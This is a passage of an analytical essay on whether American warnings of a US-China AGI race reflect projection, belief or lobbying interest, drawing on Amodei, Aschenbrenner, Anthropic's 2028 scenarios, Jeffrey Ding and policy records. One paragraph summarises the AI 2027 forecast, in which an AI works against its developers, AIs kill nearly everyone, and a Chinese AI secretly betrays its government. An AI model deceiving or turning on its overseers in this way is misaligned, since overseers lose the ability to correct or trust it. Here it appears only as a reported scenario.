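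The coalition would also try to change politics inside autocracies. Amodei wants it to offer information and AI services that censors cannot block, and he imagines every dissident carrying an AI as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. He thinks this probably requires no propaganda, only a free flow of information, but Beijing is unlikely to see much difference between the two.

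Amodei fears that autocracies will use AI for surveillance and propaganda at home and to overpower democracies. The military fear resembles his own plan, since in both cases the stronger side would use its superior force to set terms for the other. The domestic fear is the opposite of his plan, which would make it easier for citizens to remove their governments. Projection could therefore explain the military fear but not the domestic one, for which he has good evidence from China, where Beijing already censors and watches its citizens on a huge scale.

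Two years later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranked the actors he worries about by their access to AI, existing political power and record of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, though he admits this is awkward to say as the head of one. He offers no evidence of a Chinese plan for conquest. He argues that if only one country's military controlled millions of AI systems smarter than people, other countries could resist it no better than mice can resist humans. His argument is about what great power allows anyone to do, and he applies it to democracies too, which counts against the simple charge that he is projecting his own wishes onto China.

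Amodei's remedies are less even-handed. According to The Decoder, his essay sets absolute limits against mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at a democracy's own citizens, yet supports using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also worries that TikTok could carry Communist Party propaganda to American children. He would see a moral difference between the two kinds of interference, and many people would agree, but a Chinese security official would have much the same reasons to fear that disruption as Amodei has to fear propaganda on TikTok.

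In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that others privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He doesn't name them, so readers can't tell how many there are or whether any of them make policy. Amodei's published version of the strategy would leave China a place in the world on the coalition's terms.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a lead to matter far more. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led coalition destroy the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. With superintelligence, he thinks, a lead of a year or two could have the same effect, even against a nuclear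 power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its submarines and missile launchers. He wants the democracies to be about two years ahead so that they have time to slow down for safety. Once it is clear that they will win, he thinks they should offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology.

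Aschenbrenner warns that dictators could use superintelligence for world conquest and total control at home. But he also writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and accepts that the party might leave other countries alone. He doubts it because of the tens of millions who died under Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, the threat to Taiwan, and police pressure on the families of students who protest abroad. This record is a strong reason not to want to live under the party, but much weaker evidence that the party would try to rule Americans.

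So far there is little projection, since in Aschenbrenner's account America would promise restraint and China might not. But the promise might not impress Beijing, because China would receive it only after losing the ability to refuse. Aschenbrenner also lists "whether the CCP survives" among the things at stake, in an interview that Dubach (2026) quotes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

The clearest case of projection in Aschenbrenner's chapter concerns whether China would race at all. In 2024 he did not think Beijing was trying hard to build AGI. He expected it to start once AI began to automate programming and earn enormous revenues. He wrote that he would expect these developments to wake up the Chinese government "much as" they would the American one, which uses the American reaction as the model for China's. He could still turn out to be right. Unlike a guess about what Beijing would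 do with superintelligence, this forecast can be checked against what China has planned and spent since 2024.

*AI 2027* is harder to use as evidence because it is a forecast in story form. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose researchers find signs that their most capable AI is working against them. China is only a few months behind, and the company must choose between continuing and going back to a weaker model. In the race ending, it continues, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company regains control and the United States keeps its lead. The Chinese AI then secretly betrays the Chinese Communist Party, and protests in China lead to a coup and elections.

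In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government falls in the better ending, though critics sometimes place this in the race ending. This makes the scenario more awkward for Kokotajlo and colleagues, since a reader could take the overthrow of the Communist Party as part of success. But the scenario was a prediction, and they recommend something different. Their follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depicts a verified deal between the United States and China under which superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In Axios' *First look* (2026), team member Thomas Larsen asks for a transition lasting "maybe a decade or so". People in China could open the original *AI 2027* website without special software, but Chinese articles about it left out the coup and the democratic revolution, as *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*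 found.

### Would China use a lead to conquer anyone?

The blogger Arjun Panickssery makes the charge of projection most directly. In *China Derangement Syndrome* (March 2026), Panickssery collects warnings about a Chinese victory from Amodei, Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Senator Ted Cruz and others, and argues that they shift between three fears. The first is conquest, in which China overthrows Western governments. The second is a loss of prestige, in which China becomes so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, as many copied America's. The third is that China becomes too strong for Americans to overthrow its government. Panickssery thinks most of the warnings are about conquest, calls that fear unfounded, and says it is unwise to project "ideological aggression" onto the Communist Party without evidence.

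Separating the fears is useful because each calls for different evidence. The United States could lose prestige, for example, without any hostile intention on China's part, if China built cheaper and better products. Only someone who might want to overthrow the Chinese government would fear that it will become impossible to overthrow, and Panickssery cites Amodei as the clearest example.

In the passage from *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes governments that repress their own citizens, who can no longer remove them because the police and soldiers are machines that never refuse an order. The danger he describes is to people in China, which makes it a fourth fear. He adds that countries could also use AI to gain power over other countries, and calls this worse, so he fears conquest too.

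Panickssery argues from China's record that conquest is unlikely. China has one acknowledged overseas base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, whereas the United States has more than 700 bases and dozens of allies. China spends about 1.7 per cent of GDP on its armed forces, half the American share. It has unconditionally promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It has settled most of its border disputes in central and southeast Asia by compromise, often taking the smaller part of the territory, though it has not settled the one with India. Panickssery also draws on Henry Kissinger's view in *On China* that Americans feel obliged to spread their values to the whole world, while China considers its civilisation exceptional but does not seek converts.

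Several of the details are wrong. China has attacked a country with which it shares no border. Around 1411 the Ming admiral Zheng He's fleet fought the kingdom of Kotte in Sri Lanka and carried its ruler back to China. China's Mongol rulers, the Yuan dynasty, had earlier sent fleets against Japan and Java. China has also tried to topple a foreign government covertly. Mao's government armed and trained Burmese communists, who crossed from China into Burma in 1968 to fight the government there. The figure of 1.2 per cent of GDP for American foreign aid is about five times too high and seems to be aid's share of the federal budget. China and Cambodia opened a joint naval centre at Ream in 2025, so mentioning only Djibouti is now incomplete. The corrections change "never" to "rarely", but they do not make an invasion of the United States any more plausible.

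More serious objections concern what the record can show. A country that attacks only its neighbours can still expand a long way. The People's Republic fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, against India in 1962, against the Soviet Union in 1969 and against Vietnam in 1979, and it took the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974. Until recently it could not have fought far from home, so comparing its record with America's distant wars partly measures the size of each country's navy. But China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, even as its armed forces became far stronger. The United States has fought several in that time.

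Panickssery's essay does not mention Taiwan. Defenders of the argument reply that Beijing regards the island as part of China, left over from an unfinished civil war, so wanting to take it is not evidence of designs on Europe or America. That seems right about Beijing's motives. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a successful invasion would either put the supply of AI hardware under Chinese control or destroy it, and either would hurt the United States badly. Americans can therefore reasonably prepare for a war with China even if they think the fear of Chinese world conquest is nonsense.

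Beijing also acts abroad in ways that an "inward-looking" country would not. It presses foreign companies not to describe Taiwan as a separate country, and its police have pressured relatives of Chinese students who protest overseas. Under the Belt and Road Initiative, Chinese firms have built and invested across Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Building a port in Pakistan is very different from installing a government there. Still, China's policing of speech abroad is direct evidence for one American fear, so that fear need not be a projection of Americans' own wishes.

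Another objection relies on a maxim usually credited to Deng Xiaoping, that China should hide its strength and bide its time. A country would behave peacefully while it was weak whether or not it had vast ambitions, so China's past restraint would reveal very little about its intentions. Panickssery concedes something similar in an addendum. In 1895 a European could have dismissed American power because the United States had almost no army and rarely left its own continent, yet within a few decades Americans were dismantling European empires. But no amount of Chinese restraint could answer this objection, and it applies equally to India or Brazil. It also becomes weaker as China grows. The Chinese navy now has more ships than the American one, so how Beijing uses it in the 2020s is better evidence of its intentions than how Ming emperors used theirs.

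Other critics object to predicting policy from national character at all. They think states mostly pursue strategic advantage, whatever values they profess, so Kissinger's contrast between missionary America and self-contained China would have produced many bad forecasts of American conduct. Domestic politics matters too, as it did for Vladimir Putin's war in Ukraine. But if interests mostly determine policy, superintelligence could change those interests by making conquest easy and safe for the first time. One reader replied to Panickssery that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence could take over the world with almost no losses, and obviously would.

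That answer is not specific to China, since a strategist in Beijing could write the same about the United States and cite more recent wars as evidence. The argument supports preventing any country from holding a monopoly, but Aschenbrenner uses it to support an American one. For that he needs the further premise that Americans can be trusted with such power more than the Communist Party can.

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is an online discussion of whether a Chinese AGI would be worse than an American one. It began with a question from someone who was neither American nor Chinese. Those who prefer the American version point to courts, elections and a free press, which could expose a dangerous accident or stop a leader from seizing control. They also doubt that Chinese laboratories think much about keeping a superintelligence under control. Others answer that America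 would leave the gains with billionaires and that Beijing would be more likely to share them. One participant says the choice is rarely between an American AGI and a Chinese one, and more often between a Chinese AGI that arrives three to six months after America's and one that arrives six to twelve months after.

A person can accept the argument about courts and elections without believing anything about China's plans for the rest of the world. Someone who wants an American lead for that reason would still want it after proof that Beijing has no interest in conquest. This complicates the test of the belief explanation, because a judgment about institutions could keep American policy unchanged without any projection or well-founded fear of attack.

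### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes a Chinese lead in more detail than any of the individual writers do. It presents two scenarios for the year 2028. In one, Washington has tightened export controls and blocked distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster than America does.

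In both scenarios, whoever supplies the technology gains power over those who depend on it. In the first, the world economy runs on American AI, Chinese firms sell to little more than a few autocracies, and Washington has leverage over Beijing on trade and AI rules. In the second, cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there. The scenarios differ most on cyber operations. In the first, Americans use AI to defend their networks, while in the second, Chinese hackers break further into American infrastructure. The paper does not mention American hackers using the same tools against China.

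In the table above, though, most of these fears belong in the column for forecasts that Chinese evidence supports. Anthropic cites facial recognition, biometric records and monitored communications in Xinjiang; Chinese hacking of companies and government agencies; and the Chinese army's purchase of AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Beijing has already done these things, so Americans did not invent them by projecting their own thinking onto China.

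The paper is less clear about whether China is racing. Anthropic says the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage, which is not an AI race by the definition used here. Elsewhere, the paper warns of a "neck-and-neck race" and argues that the next two years may decide who leads. Its evidence of Chinese ambition is largely state spending on chips and AI, and policies to spread AI through the economy. A government that wanted a strong AI industry but had no particular interest in reaching AGI first could do both.

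Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in his newsletter with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He questions seven of the paper's assumptions, most of them about timing and capabilities. Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now spoke of 2028. Ding jokes that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away". The joke is less convincing now, given how fast models improved during 2026, and one of his readers objected at the time that he hardly considered very rapid progress.

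Ding's argument about diffusion is stronger. Anthropic says a government could put a new military capability into the field in "weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies with wide uses and found that countries took decades to absorb them. Electricity changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also mentions a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a software product without writing any code by hand, and for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. If three engineers had to reorganise their jobs that much, an army would need longer. He doubts that China would put equally good AI to use faster, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If Ding is right, a Chinese lead of a few months would matter much less than Americans fear, even if Beijing's intentions were as bad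 as they think.

Ding concedes more about Chinese intentions than the title of his essay suggests. He thinks people should worry about AI surveillance. He also finds some validity in Anthropic's argument that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software weaknesses and combine them into attacks, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it. China requires certain companies to report software weaknesses to the government, although it is unclear which companies the rules cover. But Ding rejects the further claim that a competitive China would lead to authoritarian rule around the world, which he compares to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy everywhere. Technology can also spread to other countries without the politics of the country that made it. For example, the American company Perplexity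 once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship.

Ding and Anthropic also disagree about safety. Anthropic says that a close contest pushes companies to release AI models before testing them properly, and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues partly supports this when each side can see the other's capabilities. Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and points out that stricter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

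Ding complains more broadly that Anthropic treats its beliefs as dogma and never considers what might prove them wrong. That would fit projection, but he infers the dogmatism from a policy paper, and companies seldom use policy papers to list the weaknesses of their own proposals. Anthropic's reaction to a specific piece of reassuring news about China would be better evidence, but neither side of this exchange gives an example.

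### China as a mirror

Transformer argues more broadly that American policymakers and technology leaders have turned China into a "two-dimensional mirror" for their own fears and dreams of AGI. The article also argues that companies profit from this portrayal of China, which could sustain it even if none of them were projecting. Its best evidence for projection is that Americans and Chinese talk about AGI differently. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, says Americans tell a heroic story in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and begins a new era for humanity. He does not see such an "epic, messianic narrative" in most of the Chinese discussion.

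The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can mislead because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it may mean AI with many applications rather than a machine that matches people at everything. Prominent Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will achieve it, and he and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

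These observations provide the half of the test missing from the comparison of plans. They suggest that Americans who picture Beijing as straining to win a single decisive race may be describing an idea much more common in San Francisco than in Beijing. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, though Transformer notes that they invest a fraction of what Western laboratories do. The evidence also does not show what the Communist Party would do if one of them succeeded.

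Chinese state media make the same accusation less carefully. In the Global Times column *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), Ding Gang, a senior editor at the party newspaper People's Daily, responded to an article in *The Economist* about AI in warfare. He argued that China uses AI to improve health care, supply chains and self-driving cars while the United States worries about who will use it in war, and that this "reveals the US' own aggressive intentions". He also compared today's chip restrictions to CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western governments kept advanced technology from communist countries.

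Evidence that the Chinese army buys AI too contradicts his contrast between civilian China and military America. His reasoning also implies that warning about a weapon reveals a wish to use it, which would cast suspicion on every arms control campaigner and on Global Times, which constantly warns about American hegemony. The column shows why the projection charge needs evidence about China as well as an unflattering reading of Americans.

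Americans can also misjudge Chinese strengths, which is a separate mistake from misjudging Chinese aims. In her December 2026 essay, Qian examines six beliefs that people in Washington use to argue that China is catching up or winning. They concern talent, electricity, data, commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and diffusion.

Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although news stories about famous researchers returning to China suggest that the United States is losing its experts. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, and a shortage of chips leaves their researchers less room to try new ideas. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese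 makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries begin training on much the same, mostly Western, data. Developers now get more of their gains from later stages of training, which need specialised data, and Qian thinks China's industry for producing that data is well behind.

Qian traces the errors to three habits. People mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, treat resources as capabilities, and generalise from a few striking examples. She thinks these habits come from an anxiety about losing to China, which makes people seize on whatever confirms it. Her corrections are convincing, but they cannot show that anxiety caused the mistakes. Someone who knows little about China's electricity market could misjudge it without being anxious, and a lobbyist could misrepresent it on purpose. Qian also asks only whether these advantages would let China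 overtake the US during an American slowdown. An electricity advantage that matters little over six months could matter a good deal over ten years if China solves its chip problem.

### Projection in the other direction

On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog about what AI would do to his job and to the world. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* recounts that he expected AI to match his specialised programming within a year, but kept working because other companies would build the same systems even if he stopped. He also wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be "no less than letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". Prominent Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. Commenters on Chinese technology forums called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human".

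Like Aschenbrenner, Liu fears that a rival with the most powerful AI would dominate everyone else, and he concludes that the technology must stay with people he trusts. He trusts DeepSeek because it gives its models away. He isn't projecting, because he expects Anthropic to do the opposite of what he would do. The comparison with Hitler is absurd, but Liu is right that Anthropic wants to keep the best AI out of Chinese hands. It publicly advocates a lead of one to two years, and Amodei has proposed using military superiority to make adversaries give up competing.

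A more likely example of Chinese projection, described by Patell and Guest, is that Chinese military researchers treat Google DeepMind's achievements as American state power. The party can direct Chinese companies when it chooses to, and people used to that system might easily assume that Washington directs Google in the same way. Americans make a similar assumption when they treat every DeepSeek release as a move by the Communist Party. They have better grounds for it, since the party has much more control over companies than Washington does, but that control is not evidence that a particular model came from a government plan.

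ChinaTalk adds that this hostility is growing among the Chinese who have the closest contact with American AI researchers and once held the most nuanced views of them. Some are concluding that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates the Americans. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The entente strategy is one executive's proposal, and the Trump administration departed from it in December 2025 when it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Chinese readers who mistake Amodei's essays for American policy are also misjudging a rival's intentions.

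## Lobbying and policy records

Essays like Amodei's affect policy only if people with access to the government take them up. Much of this happens in public, since companies testify to Congress, answer government consultations, buy advertisements and fund election campaigns. *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the race claim through this material. Lu's article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws heavily on the paper.

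Lu goes through statements about beating China in rough date order and compares them with what the speakers wanted, the contracts and investments they had at stake, and their connections to officials. This historical method is good for finding out who gained from the race claim but less good for establishing whether anyone would have acted differently without it, because it leaves out companies that got what they wanted without mentioning China.

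### Early uses of the claim

American fears of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China published its national AI plan. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS described the country as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up, according to a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker* (summarised in Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*). When the officials asked for evidence, Altman reportedly answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim in several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. The officials looked for such a project and found no sign of one, and one concluded that the claim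 was just "a sales pitch".

That is one official's reading of Altman's motives, and Altman may have believed a rumour. But he had a direct financial interest and, it seems, no evidence. Kanchwala adds that Altman stressed national competition to officials and international coordination to people worried about safety. One proposal inside OpenAI was to have countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for its technology. It is unclear how seriously anyone took this, but it fits poorly with a belief that Beijing was running a wartime crash programme. The officials who heard Altman's claim about a race checked it and did not believe it.

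The evidence on Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), is more direct. In April 2018 he testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused the data of millions of Facebook users. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked what sort of regulation would do no good, Zuckerberg accepted that face recognition should require special consent but said American companies had to be free to innovate in it "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*. During a break, a press photographer captured the notes he had left on the table. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes the answer he had prepared in case a senator proposed splitting up the company: "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens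 Chinese companies".

Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had jogged through Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Many Americans changed their minds about China in those years, so his change of tone is weak evidence. The notes are stronger evidence because they show his team had prepared an answer about China for an antitrust question. In August 2026 he was still recommending "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a statement that Rendall and colleagues quote.

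Defence suppliers had the most obvious commercial interest in talk of China. Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, told a House armed services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, says "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI", and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Defense Department's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. ChatGPT was released in the middle of that period, so the request might well have grown without any talk of China.

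### The 2021 commission and the chip controls

The National Security Commission on AI turned these arguments into policy recommendations. Congress created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft. The commission wrote in its 2021 report that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. All of these except the export controls would send public money towards companies like those some commissioners worked for.

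The export controls are harder to explain by commercial interests, because they reduced American chip companies' sales. WIRED traced the work behind the October 2022 controls to a few officials whose careers had overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied risks to human survival at Oxford and then worked for Schmidt's commission. People like him seem to have believed that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage.

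In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo describes how a concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI became a concern about one authoritarian state reaching AGI first. Officials who already regarded China as the main adversary could easily have made this shift with or without new information about its AGI plans.

The Biden administration's private talk matched its policy. In January 2025 two Axios journalists wrote that its senior officials were "unusually blunt in private", that every background conversation with them "came back to China", and that they had weighed every move by whether it would stop China winning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage. This is some of the best evidence that people in government believed the race claim. It is weaker than a leaked memorandum, because officials who brief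 reporters two days before leaving office usually hope their successors will keep their policies.

### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, seven years after Altman's meetings, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation in its annual report was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

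None of the report's 793 pages or 344 endnotes supports Helberg's statement. The report mentions AGI only a few times, always in passages that recommend building it. It repeatedly refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a closed model, although OpenAI is a company. It defines AGI first as systems "as good as or better than" people and then as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it's unclear what Congress would be funding.

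The commissioners may have seen secret evidence, but a commission that wants a Manhattan Project has strong reason to say so, even if it cannot give the details. The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb, but they at least knew that Germany had a nuclear programme.

Helberg may also have had a commercial motive, because he had advised Karp at Palantir, which sells AI systems to the military. He has since become an under secretary of state. But the commission has 12 members, and his tie to Palantir cannot explain why the others went along. They may have assumed that China must be doing what they would do. The report is good evidence that an official body could propose a race without examining whether China was racing, but much weaker evidence of the commissioners' motives.

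### Against regulation

Companies have used the race claim most consistently to oppose AI regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website telling Californians that a state bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but the reason he gave was that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were.

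*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, which means it sorts what people said into recurring ideas. One of those ideas is "AI nationalism". Industry witnesses linked lightly regulated AI to American values, and several senators then made the same connection. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia AI, cautioned senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach", so he presented China as an example of bad regulation as much as a faster rival.

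The order of events at a hearing is weak evidence that witnesses influenced senators, because witnesses make their statements before most of the questioning and senators had been worrying about China for years. By May 2025 both parties were saying much the same thing about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing that month, where the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". Altman, a witness, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

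That spring the industry wanted a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The legal site Lawfare quotes a trade group leader who called it "important in the race against China" and advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran its own advertisements about the race. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The moratorium was a large exception to this, as the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strike it from a budget bill. The race argument did not overcome the objections of state governments, child-safety campaigners and many Republicans.

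In its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also from 2025, OpenAI uses the claim to ask for government support as well as freedom from regulation. The submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a wider change, in which companies that had used the race to resist regulation began using it to seek state support.

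Counting mentions of China overstates the case a little. Trump's order for the plan had made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy, so companies answering the request for input had good reason to mention the main rival. OpenAI's submission therefore can't show whether its executives feared China, since they would have written much the same thing either way.

### Opposite policies from the same claim

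Nvidia and Anthropic both say that America must stay ahead of China, but they disagree about whether to sell it chips. Nvidia has called the export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. When the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, the company took a $4.5 billion charge. Phenomenal World (2025) credits personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, with persuading Trump to lift the ban. Huang argued that having China depend on American-designed chips is better than having it do without them. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which are part of the better of its two scenarios for 2028.

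| | Nvidia | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What winning means | The world uses American chips and software | American models stay well ahead |
| Policy on chips for China | Sell them | Restrict them |
| Commercial effect | More customers | Weaker Chinese competitors, more chips for American buyers |

Each company's policy suits its business. But companies use the race claim to argue both for selling and for withholding the same chip, so the claim does not determine a policy by itself, and it is difficult to treat it as a single invention of "the industry". The underlying disagreement is about whether the race has a finish line. If a lead in AGI lasts forever, a few months of Chinese progress could be disastrous and the chips should stay at home. If it doesn't, a country wins by selling its technology as widely as it can, and that contest hardly counts as an AI race by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's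 definition.

The two administrations take opposite sides in this disagreement. Trump's officials used the same terms as Biden's but meant different things by them. David Sacks, then the White House AI chief, said that winning meant the world running on "the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Both men had business ties to the industry. Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Their combined $6 million was about 2.5 per cent of the record $239 million the fund raised, so it probably gave the companies access to officials more than control over policy.

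The administration's language changed again in 2026. Before a meeting between Trump and Xi that November, Liu and Widder (2026) noted in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that the White House had called the subject of its AI talks with Beijing "superintelligence". Officials may have changed their minds as models improved, or they may only have chosen a grander word.

### Super PACs and data centres

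In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support pro-industry candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two more super PACs, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere.

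A linked group, Build American AI, took the message to social media in 2026. A WIRED investigation found that marketing agencies were offering influencers about $5,000 for a TikTok video. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* reproduces a sample script, in which the speaker has just learned that China might get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs, and ends with "I'm Team USA!" People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper and readily presents American anxiety as something that companies bought. Still, a paid script is clear evidence that fear of China is being used to persuade people, whether or not the person reading it believes it. The fears chosen for this script, about children's data and jobs, have nothing to do with who reaches AGI first.

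By then the industry's most pressing domestic problem was opposition to data centres. In a Gallup poll that spring, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their area, according to Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*. Some of the industry's allies suggested that Chinese propaganda was partly responsible. The head of the American Edge Project wrote that Beijing, unable to build faster than the United States, was trying to persuade Americans to handcuff themselves. Experts quoted in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) considered the theory far-fetched. Sacks of New America thinks Chinese state media exploit arguments that Americans are already having, and were probably "riding that wave". The industry's allies also attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese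 scholars.

In this case, a claim that began as a prediction about China is being used to accuse Americans. Rising electricity bills, noise and water use are enough to explain why people object to a data centre next door, and the industry benefits if their objections seem to come from abroad. Common Dreams goes further and calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". Evidence about advertising cannot support that, because a company can exaggerate a real threat.

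### Belief and use together

Some advocates of the race claim have given up revenue. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to Chinese-owned companies, which Amodei has said cost several hundred million dollars. A company that used China only as a slogan would have kept those customers. The decision also helped Anthropic's standing with American security officials, who are customers too, but this is an indirect way to make money. Aschenbrenner's case is more ambiguous. Shortly after publishing his essays on AGI, he started a fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. He profits if people believe him, but he has also staked his career on being right.

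*AI American Dream*, which Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that China has so little computing power that restrictions work. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output of advanced AI computing power will equal that of 62,000 to 160,000 units of one leading Nvidia chip model, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of the shortage. Anthropic would gain from restrictions whether or not Feith is right, so its interest in them isn't evidence against his claim. His figures show that the controls can hold Chinese companies back, but not that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first, since a country that wanted chips for hospitals and factories would face the shortage too.

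Chan, who doubts that Beijing is fixated on AGI, told Congress that China is "running several different AI races" and that Washington should respond with export controls, help for data centres and support for open models. His recommendations include much of what the AI industry asks for, but they don't depend on its main premise, that the US and China are racing to AGI. Lobbyists would therefore still have a respectable case for many of these policies if that premise were false.

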